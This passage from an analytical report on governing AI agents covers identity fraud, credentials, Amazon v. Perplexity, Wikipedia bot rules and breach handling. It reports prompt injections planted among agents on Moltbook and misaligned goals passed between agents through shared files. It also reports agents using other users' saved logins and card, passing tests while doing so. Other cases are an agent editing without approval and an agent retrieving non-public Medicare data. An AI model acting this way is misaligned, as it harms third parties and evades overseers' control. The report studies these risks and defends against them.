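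Reid and colleagues treat these figures as some evidence of identity fabrication. The figures show that the number of accounts was a poor guide to the number of people involved, but not how many owners posed as independent agents to win votes. The average may also be misleading, since a few people running scripts could have created most of the accounts. Many accounts probably did nothing, since Zhang, Mei and colleagues, in *Agents in the Wild*, counted only 27,269 agents during nine days of observation, less than 2% of the registered total.

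Wiz also found that the database exposed every registered agent's token, which anyone could use to take over that agent's account, including accounts with high reputations. Limiting new accounts would therefore not have been enough to make Moltbook's reputation scores trustworthy.

### Credentials and quotas per principal

The obvious fix is to set quotas per principal, so that twenty agents working for one person share 650 requests. A gym can do this easily because its members already have accounts, so it only has to count each agent's requests toward the quota of the member who uses that agent. A service open to strangers needs somebody else to vouch for them. John Douceur, who described the Sybil attack in 2002, argued that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities can't rule out the attack under realistic conditions.

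An agent credential could work like this:

1. An issuer, such as a bank or a government office, checks who Marcus is and gives him one root credential.
2. Marcus's agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
3. The issuer signs a statement that the agent with this public key acts for the holder of Marcus's credential.
4. When the agent visits a service, the service sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the service checks both signatures.

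The private key never leaves the agent, so someone who stole the service's database could not use it to impersonate the agent. Moltbook's tokens worked more like passwords, so anyone who could read an agent's token could impersonate that agent.

The limit of one root credential per person is essential. Reid and colleagues compare the missing issuer of agent credentials to Let's Encrypt, which made secure web connections nearly universal by automatically giving websites free certificates. Let's Encrypt is a good model for getting a standard adopted, but its certificates show only that somebody controls a web address, and one person can buy hundreds of addresses. An agent credential that was equally easy to get would prove that two requests came from the same agent, but it wouldn't show whether two agents had the same owner.

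People can also lend or sell verified identities, and one person may own several companies. Credentials therefore make false names more expensive but don't prevent them. In the auction, Y's user gained 7 dollars from the second name. Paying 10 dollars to rent an identity would have made the trick unprofitable for a single auction, but perhaps not for someone who could use the identity every week.

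### Signed web requests

Most websites don't need to know who Marcus is, but they may want to know whose software is visiting. A program can identify itself as any browser or bot, so a site that accepts this without checking is easy to fool.

A scheme called Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a signature. The operator publishes a public key on its own website, and its agents sign each request they send. The signature covers the address of the site being visited and an expiry time. The request also includes the key's location, so the site can fetch the key and check the signature. Someone who copies the signature can't use it on another site, or on the same site after it expires.

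OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, can check such signatures. It is much less clear what share of all agents sign their requests. Reid and colleagues conclude that a significant share of agents have no verifiable identity, and they advise organisations to use markers like these signatures even where sites don't enforce them. They find that the standards for credentials are mature but that no issuer is widely trusted. Agent identification is further ahead in payments, because card networks already know the cardholder. According to *Agents of Chaos*, the American standards agency NIST announced an initiative in February 2026 that prioritises agent identity and authorization.

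A signature of this kind usually identifies the operator, not the principal. If a thousand people use ChatGPT's agent on the same site, all their requests carry OpenAI's signature. A quota per signature would make them all share one allowance, while a quota per agent would let one person get twenty allowances by running twenty agents. The site needs the signature to stop impostors and a credential from each principal to count people.

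### Privacy and anonymous use

Tying every agent to a person would let websites and governments follow what people do through their agents. Someone whose agent looks up an illness or reports an employer's misconduct has good reason to stay anonymous.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that an agent can be linked to an identity without making that identity public. They compare the link to a car's licence plate, which leads to the driver only through a registry. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, or it could confirm only that a real person is responsible.

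A service can even enforce a quota without learning the name. The issuer gives Marcus a secret key and calculates a separate code for each service:

code = HMAC(Marcus's key, "tennis club")

All of Marcus's agents show the club the same code, so the club can add up their requests. The gym gets a different code, so the club and the gym can't compare records to learn that they share a customer. In this simple version the issuer learns which services Marcus uses, though more elaborate cryptography can prevent that.

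The intermediary is also an attractive target for attackers. Moltbook's database exposed 35,000 email addresses, and a registry linking people to everything their agents did would be far more sensitive. People without official documents may also be unable to get a credential.

Requiring identification makes sense only where the number of participants affects the result, as in votes, reviews, auctions and large quotas. Reading a public page at a moderate rate shouldn't require it.

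### Agents that people run themselves

Software like OpenClaw, which people host themselves, leaves a gap in any such scheme. A company that hosts agents can issue credentials to its customers, but Reid and colleagues note that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and that no company has an incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't control. Banning self-hosted agents would punish hobbyists and people who run their own agents to protect their privacy.

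A service could instead give all unidentified agents one shared allowance, say 2,000 requests an hour. An attacker who opens a thousand more accounts then takes nothing from identified users' allowances. But the pool does very little to protect honest anonymous users. If 999 of the 1,000 agents in the pool belong to one person, an equal division gives the remaining agent 2 requests an hour. Anonymous agents therefore still need an affordable way to identify themselves without revealing their names.

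### Instructions that other agents read

A credential limits how many agents somebody can pass off as independent, but not how many agents will read what one of them writes.

The 506 planted instructions on Moltbook mentioned earlier come from the *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), by the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway. Its researchers analysed 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments and found about one planted instruction for every 45. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published on its author's personal website, reports a much higher share of about 10% in a larger collection. The rate therefore seems to depend heavily on what researchers count and when.

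Neither figure measures how often the instructions worked. An experiment by Zenity Labs provides better evidence of influence. The company posted links to a harmless website it controlled, and within a week agents at more than 1,000 distinct addresses had visited it, according to The Decoder. The visits show that strangers' posts could steer agents on a large scale, although following a link is a much smaller step than harming someone.

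People were responsible for much of this. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* quotes one of the researchers as saying that somebody had instructed the most manipulative agents to act that way.

The danger grows if readers pass the content on. Suppose each affected agent shares a summary with three others and half of them adopt it. Each then affects 1.5 more on average, so a chain that starts with one agent reaches about 58 new agents in its tenth round. If a warning label lowers adoption from half to 30%, each affects only 0.9 more, and the whole chain reaches about 10 agents on average before it dies out. A limit on sharing can therefore be useful even if it doesn't stop every copy.

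Tools can spread influence in the same way. According to Reid and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the share of tools agents can connect to that showed signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Most of these AI authors were ordinary coding agents, so the rise isn't a sign of malice, but a fault in a popular tool reaches every agent that uses it. Publishers can sign their tools so that an agent can check where one came from. The signature doesn't prove that the tool is safe, but it lets a registry withdraw everything a bad publisher released.

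If one route is closed, content may still spread through another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals and switched off the agents' memory. Some agents passed the goals to later agents through shared files.

### Contamination between users of one assistant

These problems can arise without a hostile agent or a public platform. Suppose Priya tells her company's assistant that by "last year" she means the past twelve months, and the assistant saves this in a memory that all employees share. When Marcus asks for last year's sales, the assistant applies Priya's definition and gives him the wrong figure without warning.

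*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested cases like this with two assistants, one that searches hospital databases and one in a simulated Slack workspace. The researchers wrote 34 reasonable conventions for one user to introduce, then gave related tasks to other users. The conventions changed the later user's result in 57 to 71% of runs, depending on the dataset. The researchers had chosen tasks that the assistant got right without the conventions, so these rates measure how easily contamination happens, not how common it is in offices. They also used GPT-4o, an old model.

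Many of the errors were hard to notice. In one of the two hospital datasets, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers.

Yang, Li and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions from the text before the assistant stored it. This cut contamination from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41% in the two hospital datasets. The hospital assistant also stored the computer code it had used to answer each question, which the cleaning did not change, so a rounding rule removed from the text could remain in the code.

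Newer models can make the same kind of mistake with other people's accounts. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studied this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. When one memory held all users' saved logins, a search returned someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Agents rarely used these logins. One model used them in none of the 60 runs in one set and in three of the 60 runs in another.

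The risk was much higher when the memory lacked the user's login but contained someone else's. The researchers created this situation in 35 tasks and tested seven models on them, changing only the wording of the memory.

| How the memory described the login | Runs that used the other person's account (of 245) | Range across models (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| As the user's record, with no owner named | 209 | 28–33 |
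| The same, with the owner's name in a tag at the end | 116 | 0–28 |
| The same, with the tag and a warning | 47 | 0–23 |
| As a note from an earlier session, with no owner named | 60 | 0–20 |
| The same note, beginning with the owner's name | 1 | 0–1 |

Naming the owner at the start of the note nearly eliminated the problem. A tag at the end worked for some models and hardly at all for others. The first row is a deliberately unfair test of the agents, because the login was recorded in memory as their user's, but a badly designed memory could easily contain the same entry.

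Checking only whether the agent finished its task would have missed some of the harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official tests while using someone else's account. One agent bought earbuds with another person's saved card and passed all nine tests.

### Keeping memories apart and recording their source

The most reliable limit is a separate memory for each user. In So and colleagues' experiments, only separate memories kept other people's logins out of search results. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes other tests with synthetic users, in which checking who owned each memory before the agent saw it was also enough.

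With separate memories, Marcus's assistant can't learn from a mistake Priya's has already made. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by comparing separate memories with a design that shares know-how but keeps each person's preferences private. On a web navigation test, sharing know-how raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains on the other two tests were mostly smaller. Letting assistants also see other users' preferences usually made the average results worse.

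Full separation therefore lowers performance by a few points, which seems worthwhile for an assistant that handles money or medical records. For a team that writes code together, sharing know-how may be worth the extra risk. But the hospital experiments show that know-how and preferences are hard to separate once both are in the same piece of code.

Anything users share should carry a record of who wrote it, the task it was written for and its intended audience. The record has to come from the system that signed the user in. When So and colleagues labelled a login with the wrong owner, much of the misuse returned. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, adds the sensible rule that saving something to a shared memory must never widen its audience. A note meant for Priya's team should stay with that team unless someone with the authority to share it more widely decides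 to.

Labels also reduced task completion. Each model completed three to five fewer tasks with notes that named the owner, even when every login in the memory was correct.

### How a small group changes a convention

False identities and shared content are most powerful together, because agents and people often follow what everyone else does. A group that refuses to change can exploit this tendency.

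A simple model shows how. Agents meet in random pairs and use one of two names for the same thing. Each agent uses whichever name at least two of its last three partners used, except for a committed share c that always uses the new name. If a share p currently uses the new name, the chance that an ordinary agent has met it at least twice in three meetings is 3p² − 2p³. The share using it next is therefore

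c + (1 − c)(3p² − 2p³)

With 10 committed agents out of 100, the new name spreads to about 17 agents and stops. With 12, it keeps spreading until everyone uses it. The threshold is one ninth, or about 11%. In a forum of 700 agents, one owner with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, would exceed that threshold.

In a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of 20 to 30 people agreed on a name for a face in a photograph, and then confederates pushed a different name. They were likely to succeed once they made up about 25% of the group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli ran a similar experiment with language models in 2025. The models settled on shared conventions without central direction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The size of the minority needed varied greatly between models, partly because the models were more likely to choose some names from the start.

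These conventions were arbitrary, and agents should be harder to sway when they can check the answer. Still, Reid and colleagues cite debates between agents in which adding one persuasive adversary lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The obvious limit is to count principals instead of accounts whenever a system shows how many others agree. The owner of 88 accounts would then count once, though this would not help against 88 separate people who coordinated.

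### Advantages that compound

An agent can also come to dominate a service without deception, if each success helps it succeed again. There is less evidence for this than for false identities or contamination.

In experiments by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, more capable agents negotiated better deals than weaker ones. Tomašev and colleagues extrapolate from this that a user who can afford the best agent will gain on every deal, and that agents may negotiate so often that small gains add up to a large gap between users. As an illustration, if a better agent increased its user's budget by 1% per deal and the user reinvested everything, 50 deals would multiply the budget by 1.6 and 500 deals by about 145. Nobody has shown that agents' winnings are used to buy more computing power that then wins better deals.

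The evidence on reputation is better, but most of it comes from studies of people. Salganik, Dodds and Watts showed in 2006 that when listeners could see how often others had downloaded a song, popular songs became more popular, and it became harder to predict which songs would succeed. Agents might strengthen the effect. Reid and colleagues cite research in which language models gave praise more weight than criticism when they summarised opinions about other agents. It is still only a prediction that agents with good reputations will lock out better newcomers.

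The most speculative case is agents taking control of a registry, the directory that other agents consult to find tools or partners. Agents in AI Village have built a public page where outside agents can contact them, and have listed themselves in agent directories. So agents already add to shared infrastructure, but Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed them taking control of it at scale.

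### Ceilings, decay and resets

A service that keeps reputation scores can limit an established agent's lead by reducing every score a little each month. Suppose a good agent earns 10 points a month. After five years it has 600, while an equally good newcomer has 120 after one year. If every score instead loses 10% of its value each month before new points are added, no agent earning 10 points a month can get above 100. The established agent then has nearly 100 and the newcomer has about 72, so customers have much more reason to try the newcomer.

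Decay is not enough if a high score attracts more customers. An established agent that earns 50 points a month would still approach 500. The service could cap the points that count each month, or send a small share of customers to newcomers so they have a chance to earn points.

Decay also lets bad ratings fade, so a dishonest agent could wait a year and start again with a nearly clean record. The service could make bad ratings fade more slowly, but then the agent has a reason to abandon its name and register a new one. Friedman and Resnick argued in 2001 that when new names are easy to get, everyone has to distrust newcomers, even honest ones. Credentials tied to a principal would reduce that problem, because the bad record would stay with the person who ran the agent.

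Resetting all scores at once is simpler and more drastic. It removes an entrenched lead, but it also erases the warnings that customers rely on, and an agent that knows when the reset is coming has little reason to behave well just before it. A service would do better to reset scores only when it finds that someone has manipulated them.

These corrections work best for advantages that a service records itself. Advantages from wealth are harder to correct, because a user can buy a better agent with money from any source, and no single booking site or marketplace can cap that spending.

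## Deciding who sets the limits: user, platform or public authority

Every limit described so far needs somebody with the right to impose it, and users, platforms and public authorities often want different things. Suppose a clinic releases cancelled appointments on its website, and a patient who works nights wants an agent to watch for one and book it. The clinic's terms forbid automated booking. If the agent books anyway, patients without agents will find fewer appointments left. If the clinic enforces its ban, the appointments will go to people who have time to keep refreshing the page. Either outcome affects other patients, but neither the user nor the clinic has to consult them.

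A patient has the right to book an appointment herself. The dispute is over whether she may have software book it for her when the platform objects.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading court case on this question concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has a built-in assistant that can use a customer's Amazon account and place orders.

Amazon says the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed itself, according to Retail Insight Network. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies then agreed to pause such shopping. Amazon also claims that it detected Comet on its site in August 2025. Amazon sent Perplexity a letter demanding that it stop, and sued four days later, on 4 November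 2025.

Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and refusing to identify its agents, according to CX Dive. Amazon also argued that Comet put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both could be right, since an agent can hide what it is and also threaten a platform's income.

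On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, in San Francisco, temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. Under her ruling, an agent's continued access may be illegal once a website prohibits it, even with the user's permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, paused the ban on 17 March, according to Law360, and overturned it on 4 August.

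The appeals court's decision rested on how Comet works. As Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes it, the user gives an instruction, and the browser on the user's computer exchanges pages with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

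The Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had argued in a brief to the court that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to collect information from websites (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as limiting their ruling to "access" under the hacking law, on the evidence before them, so it does not establish a right to use agents. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves the users, since Amazon might have claims against them if they are the ones accessing it.

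Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

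On 1 December a judge dismissed some of the new claims but let those about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). As of early December 2026, no court had finally decided whether Perplexity broke the law. The technical details will probably matter a great deal, because the August ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

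### What a platform can do without a court

Perplexity's victory in August did not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent. On 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, a Meta assistant that can shop for its users. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

Other means of refusal would have been weaker, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*. Websites can publish a robots.txt file, which names programs and lists the pages they should not visit. Amazon's file excludes 99 named programs, but Meta had published no name for Muse, and a program can ignore the file anyway. Meta had also announced that Muse's browsing would appear as the user's own activity. Amazon's conditions of use do apply, but they bind the shopper, while most of Amazon's complaints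 are about Meta.

A platform that loses in court can still keep agents out if it can detect them. Amazon has the engineers to do that, but a small clinic may have only its terms of service, which an agent can break without anyone noticing.

Other customers and sellers had little part in this dispute. Automated shopping might weaken the fraud checks that protect them, or make sellers pay for advertisements that no person saw. It might also lower prices. A court deciding who "accesses" a server doesn't weigh those effects.

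### What control does to investment

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the dispute as an economic problem. A user already has the right to shop in her own account, but no contract clearly settles who decides whether an AI agent may do it for her. The paper compares giving that decision to the platform with giving it to the user.

Their model has three parties. Before they know how the gains will be shared, each spends money that is useful mainly in this relationship. The user sets up workflows, the agent's provider adapts it to the site, and the platform builds its login and fraud checks. They then bargain, and each gets its *Shapley value*, which is the average amount a party adds when the three join in every possible order. For the provider, this comes to

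(2G + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6

where G is the gain when all three cooperate, after subtracting any harm. UA is what the user and the provider could achieve without the platform, AP what the provider and the platform could achieve without the user, and UP what the user and the platform could achieve without the provider.

Suppose G is $90, UP is $30 (ordinary shopping by hand) and AP is $18. If the platform can block agents, UA is $0. If the user has a protected right to use an agent, the agent can still do some work without the platform's cooperation, so let UA be $24.

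| Share of the gain | Platform control | User control |
|---|---|---|
| User | 29 | 33 |
| Agent provider | 23 | 27 |
| Platform | 38 | 30 |

The total is 90 either way, but how it is divided affects what people do beforehand. A provider will spend less on adapting its agent if it expects the platform to threaten it with exclusion afterwards. Economists call this *hold-up*, and it is the main drawback of platform control in the model.

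User control reduces hold-up, but the provider still spends too little on safety because it receives only a third (2/6) of any change in G. If a safeguard costs 4 dollars and prevents 9 dollars of harm, the provider receives only 3 dollars of that benefit. It therefore doesn't build the safeguard, even though doing so would make everyone together 5 dollars better off.

The problem is probably worse for bystanders than the model suggests. The model subtracts all harm, including harm to bystanders, from the gain the three parties divide, as if they bore it themselves. If the 9 dollars of harm fell on a patient who lost an appointment, the provider might gain nothing by preventing it, unless the law made the provider pay for the harm.

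### The assumptions behind the result

The result depends on Shapley bargaining and on the parties being unable to fix their investments by contract in advance. Zhang and Xu also assume that each party's investment makes the others' investments more productive, and that the investments reach a stable equilibrium that changes smoothly when conditions change.

Another assumption, which matters more for safety, is that a single number represents everything the provider invests, so making the agent more capable also makes it safer. User control raises that number, so harm in the equations is never higher under user control than under platform control. Yet the paper argues for platform control partly because it protects others from risky agents. This may well be true, but the model leaves out providers that spend heavily on speed and hardly anything on safety. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they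 can't separate the two kinds of spending.

In the paper's analysis, user control looks better when the user and the agent create most of the value, and platform control looks better when infrastructure, privacy or risks to others matter most. The proof that a dividing line exists between the two cases assumes that the advantage switches sides once, and it applies only near that switch. The simulations are illustrations, not estimates of the effects in any real dispute.

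### A conditional right to use an agent

Zhang and Xu propose *certified delegation* as a compromise. An agent would have to show that its user authorised it and can withdraw that permission. It would also have to keep auditable records, respect rate limits, collect little data and meet a security standard. A platform could refuse an agent that failed these requirements, but it could not refuse a compliant agent merely for being software.

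The right would cover only what the user could already do in the account. It would not allow an agent to defeat a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs), get around payment security or expose more of other people's data than its task requires.

This is a sensible division of control because the platform loses only the power to refuse safe agents. But patients without agents benefit only if the standard accounts for them. An agent could identify its user, keep perfect records and check the clinic's page at a modest rate, and still take every cancelled appointment before anyone else saw it. The clinic would need another rule, such as reserving half the appointments for people who telephone.

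The right standard also depends on the service. Zhang and Xu contrast online shopping with messaging, using a dispute between the Chinese messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao. An agent inside a messaging account reads messages from other people, who did not authorise the agent. The account holder's permission therefore counts for less there than in a shopping account.

### How safety limits can shut out rivals

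If a platform writes the standard, it may write one that suits its own business. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) look for warnings in four older technologies that promised to act for users, including ad blockers.

In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, called Manifest V3. Ad blockers could previously inspect and cancel each request a page made. Under the new rules they had to give the browser a limited list of filters in advance. Google did not ban ad blockers, and it gave security and speed as its reasons for the change. The old rules did let malicious extensions see a great deal, and about 90% of the filters in the most popular filter list went unused in typical browsing. But Google also had an interest in the outcome. Since 2019 Chrome has enforced advertising standards written by an industry group that Google co-founded, and Google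 is the largest seller of the advertising those standards cover.

Extension developers still disagree about how much the change weakened ad blocking. Firefox kept the old rules, so users who cared could switch. Gamba and colleagues argue that losing the ability to challenge such decisions mattered more. Once a company builds a disputed choice into software, it looks like a technical detail, and people no longer have an obvious place to object. They found the same pattern in spam filtering, where inboxes got much better but outsiders lost organised ways to contest what the filters blocked.

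Gamba and colleagues think agents may be heading the same way. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation. Platform providers make up the foundation's governing board, and organisations representing users have no formal standing. Four earlier cases can't prove that agents will follow the same course, and Gamba and colleagues say that decisions about agents remain open to challenge. The cases are still a good reason to give users and bystanders votes on any body that certifies agents.

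Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) that if the companies that dominate search, shopping and communication also control people's agents, the agents will increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave their platforms. They want agents that answer to their users, supported by public access to computing power and models, open standards, and regulation that stops platforms from excluding competitors. The proposal protects users well, but an agent that is completely loyal to its user can harm bystanders.

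### The platforms' reply

Amazon argues that a business may choose its intermediaries. According to Constantin, Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

The comparison is fair on openness but works less well for the right to refuse, because a delivery app deals with restaurants as a separate business, while Muse acts for a customer who already has an account. A closer comparison might be a customer who sends an assistant to the shop with a list. The shop could turn the assistant away, but most people would want to know why.

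Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse can be sorted by who would be harmed and whether an agent could meet the objection.

| Amazon's objection | Who could be harmed | Could an agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Muse doesn't identify itself | Amazon, and other customers if fraud is harder to spot | Yes, by signing its requests |
| It appears to store customers' login details | Mainly the user | Yes, by using a limited credential from Amazon |
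| It collects account data | Mainly the user | Yes, by collecting less |
| It bypasses Amazon's personalised pages | Amazon, and perhaps the user, who gets less relevant suggestions | Not without giving up much of its purpose |

Meta denies that Muse can see people's passwords. If Amazon is right that it can, though, the login and identification objections look protective. The personalisation objection looks more commercial, because the user chose an agent that shops differently.

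A platform that sets a protective limit should state which harm the limit is meant to prevent, and should lift it for any agent that no longer causes that harm. The limit should also apply to the platform's own assistant. A rule is much more likely to be exclusionary if it blocks every outside agent, however it behaves, while the platform's own agent does the same work. A platform that wants others to accept its limits as protective could publish its evidence and let an independent party hear appeals.

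These tests should allow for an organization's size. A volunteer forum or a village clinic may ban all agents because it can't afford the checks needed to tell good ones from bad ones. That is less worrying than the same ban from a company that can afford the checks and has few competitors.

### Wikipedia's procedure for bots

The people affected can also set the limits. English Wikipedia has long required approval for bots, the programs that edit its pages automatically, and volunteer editors run the approval process. These editors would also have to clean up after a bad bot.

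1. The operator creates a separate account for the bot and files a public request describing the task, how the bot will do it and how fast it will edit.
2. Any editor can comment. Members of the Bot Approvals Group, who are experienced volunteers, check that the task is useful and harmless and that other editors support it.
3. The group may then allow a short trial, often of about 50 edits, and editors inspect the results.
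4. If the trial goes well, the group approves that task. A substantially different task needs a new request.
5. Any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions, and any editor can ask the group to reconsider its approval.

The bot policy suggests about one edit every ten seconds for work that isn't urgent. That allows 8,640 edits a day, far more than anyone would want to check. At that rate, a trial of 50 edits takes just over eight minutes, and a volunteer can read all of them.

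The procedure works partly because every Wikipedia edit is public and anyone can easily undo one. Most bots also do a narrow job, such as repairing broken links. An agent that decides for itself what to do next has no fixed task for the group to approve, and it may do things that are harder to undo than an edit, such as cancelling a gym reservation.

Wikipedia editors have applied their rules to AI agents fairly strictly. In March 2026 they adopted a guideline against using language models to write or rewrite articles, with narrow exceptions for translation and for light editing of one's own text. That month, according to 404 Media, they also blocked an agent that was editing as TomWikiAssist without bot approval. The agent then published blog posts complaining about the block, much as the matplotlib agent had done.

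An approval requirement can't restrain an operator who never applies, at least until somebody notices. It also covers only editing, and the agents that Wikimedia linked to OpenAI mainly searched and downloaded pages, so the foundation that runs the servers had to deal with them.

### Paying for an agent's authority

*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes a more general version of control by the people affected, in which stakeholders fund an agent's authority or withhold it. An agent can no longer act once it loses their support. The advantage over a single approval is that people can change their minds as they see what the agent does.

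The author concedes that the agent can sway the people who vote on it, which is a serious weakness. Suppose an agent needs support from 500 of a club's 1,000 members and has 460. It has to win over only 40 of the 540 opponents, or about 7%. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems out-argued elite debaters, which suggests that this might not be difficult.

Wikipedia's procedure is less exposed to this danger because editors judge the results of a trial as well as what was promised. A club that funded an agent could likewise give members a record of what the agent did and whom it affected, and forbid the agent to contact members about the vote. The club would also need to limit each person to one vote, since members with several accounts or more money to contribute could otherwise outvote everyone else.

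### What public rules require

People affected by an agent cannot easily organise to control it when they are strangers to each other, as the clinic's patients are. A legislature can act for them, but few existing laws deal with agents' effects on third parties, and most protect only against certain kinds of harm.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This rule has applied since August 2026 and protects anyone an agent contacts, not just its user. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks to public safety and fundamental rights. The Act's stricter duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, mostly don't apply yet.

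European data protection law covers more everyday cases. It requires a company to have a legal basis before its agent processes a stranger's personal data, so it would apply to an office agent that reads Priya's calendar. But it exempts purely personal or household activity, which may often include running an agent at home for private errands.

The United States has no general federal law on agents' conduct. The CFAA protects computers from unauthorised access, with the uncertainty that the Amazon case has exposed. A much narrower law, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, forbids getting around a ticket seller's purchase limits for events at venues that hold more than 200 people. This is a public rule that protects other people in a queue, but it wouldn't cover a gym class. In California, since January 2026, a developer or user whom somebody sues over harm from an AI system can't defend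 themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously. (Compensation is a matter for the next section.)

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to explicitly recognizing bystanders. It defines "affected persons" separately from users, as people whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product significantly affects. Someone who lost a place in a gym class would probably not qualify. Affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible.

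None of these rules gives users a general right to send an agent onto a platform that refuses it. European law lets people move their data between services, but as Zhang and Xu point out, a platform can comply with that law and still ban agents from its accounts.

For now, users and platforms settle most of their conflicts themselves, and the platform usually has the stronger position. It makes sense for users to decide what their agents are for, and for platforms to set the limits that protect other people, because a platform can see all the agents at once. Public authorities are most needed to review platforms' refusals and to protect people whom neither users nor platforms have a reason to consider.

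How much users, platforms and public authorities can each do depends on the setting. Amazon's marketplace is closest to federated governance, with Amazon making the rules, but it becomes more like an open environment when an agent passes for a human customer. Public law applies in all three settings, so the table lists it only where nobody else can set rules that bind everyone.

| Limit | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environment |
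|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent may read or change | The organisation, for every agent | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared service for the requests it receives | Each deployer for its own agents, and each service for its own data |
| How much it may use or hold | The organisation | The operator of the shared service, under the agreed rules | Each service, for its own resources only |
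| Whom it may contact, and how | The organisation | The participants, through rules that the operator enforces | The deployer. Recipients can refuse contact, and the law can require disclosure |
| Proof of whose agent it is | The organisation, through its own accounts | The operator, as a condition of entry | Each service can ask for proof, but only the law can require it everywhere |
| Exclusion or shutdown | The organisation can do both | The operator can exclude an agent, and its owner can shut it down | Each service can try to block it, and its deployer or host can shut it down. A court can order either |

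## Detecting a breach, undoing it and compensating those affected

Any limit can fail, and a bystander who loses something as a result usually depends on others to put it right. That involves six jobs, and the agent's operator (whoever runs it) and the service it acted on can each do only some of them.

1. Notice the breach. An operator that monitors its agent can do this within minutes, and a service can if somebody looks for unusual requests.
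2. Trace the act to a principal. The service can often find the account within an hour, but it may need the operator's records to learn who was behind it.
3. Stop the agent. The operator can switch it off at once, while the service can only try to block it.
4. Tell the people affected, ideally within a day or two. The operator knows what the agent did and the service knows whose booking or data it was, so they usually have to cooperate.
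5. Reverse as much as possible. This mostly falls to the service, and it gets harder as other people act on the change.
6. Compensate people for the rest. The operator or the principal pays, perhaps after months of argument.

A well-prepared operator and service could manage those times. In the best-documented case so far, everything took much longer.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during a test. It entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct much of what followed. The dates below are in Australian time, so the access is dated 19 June, although it was still 18 June in America.

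| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
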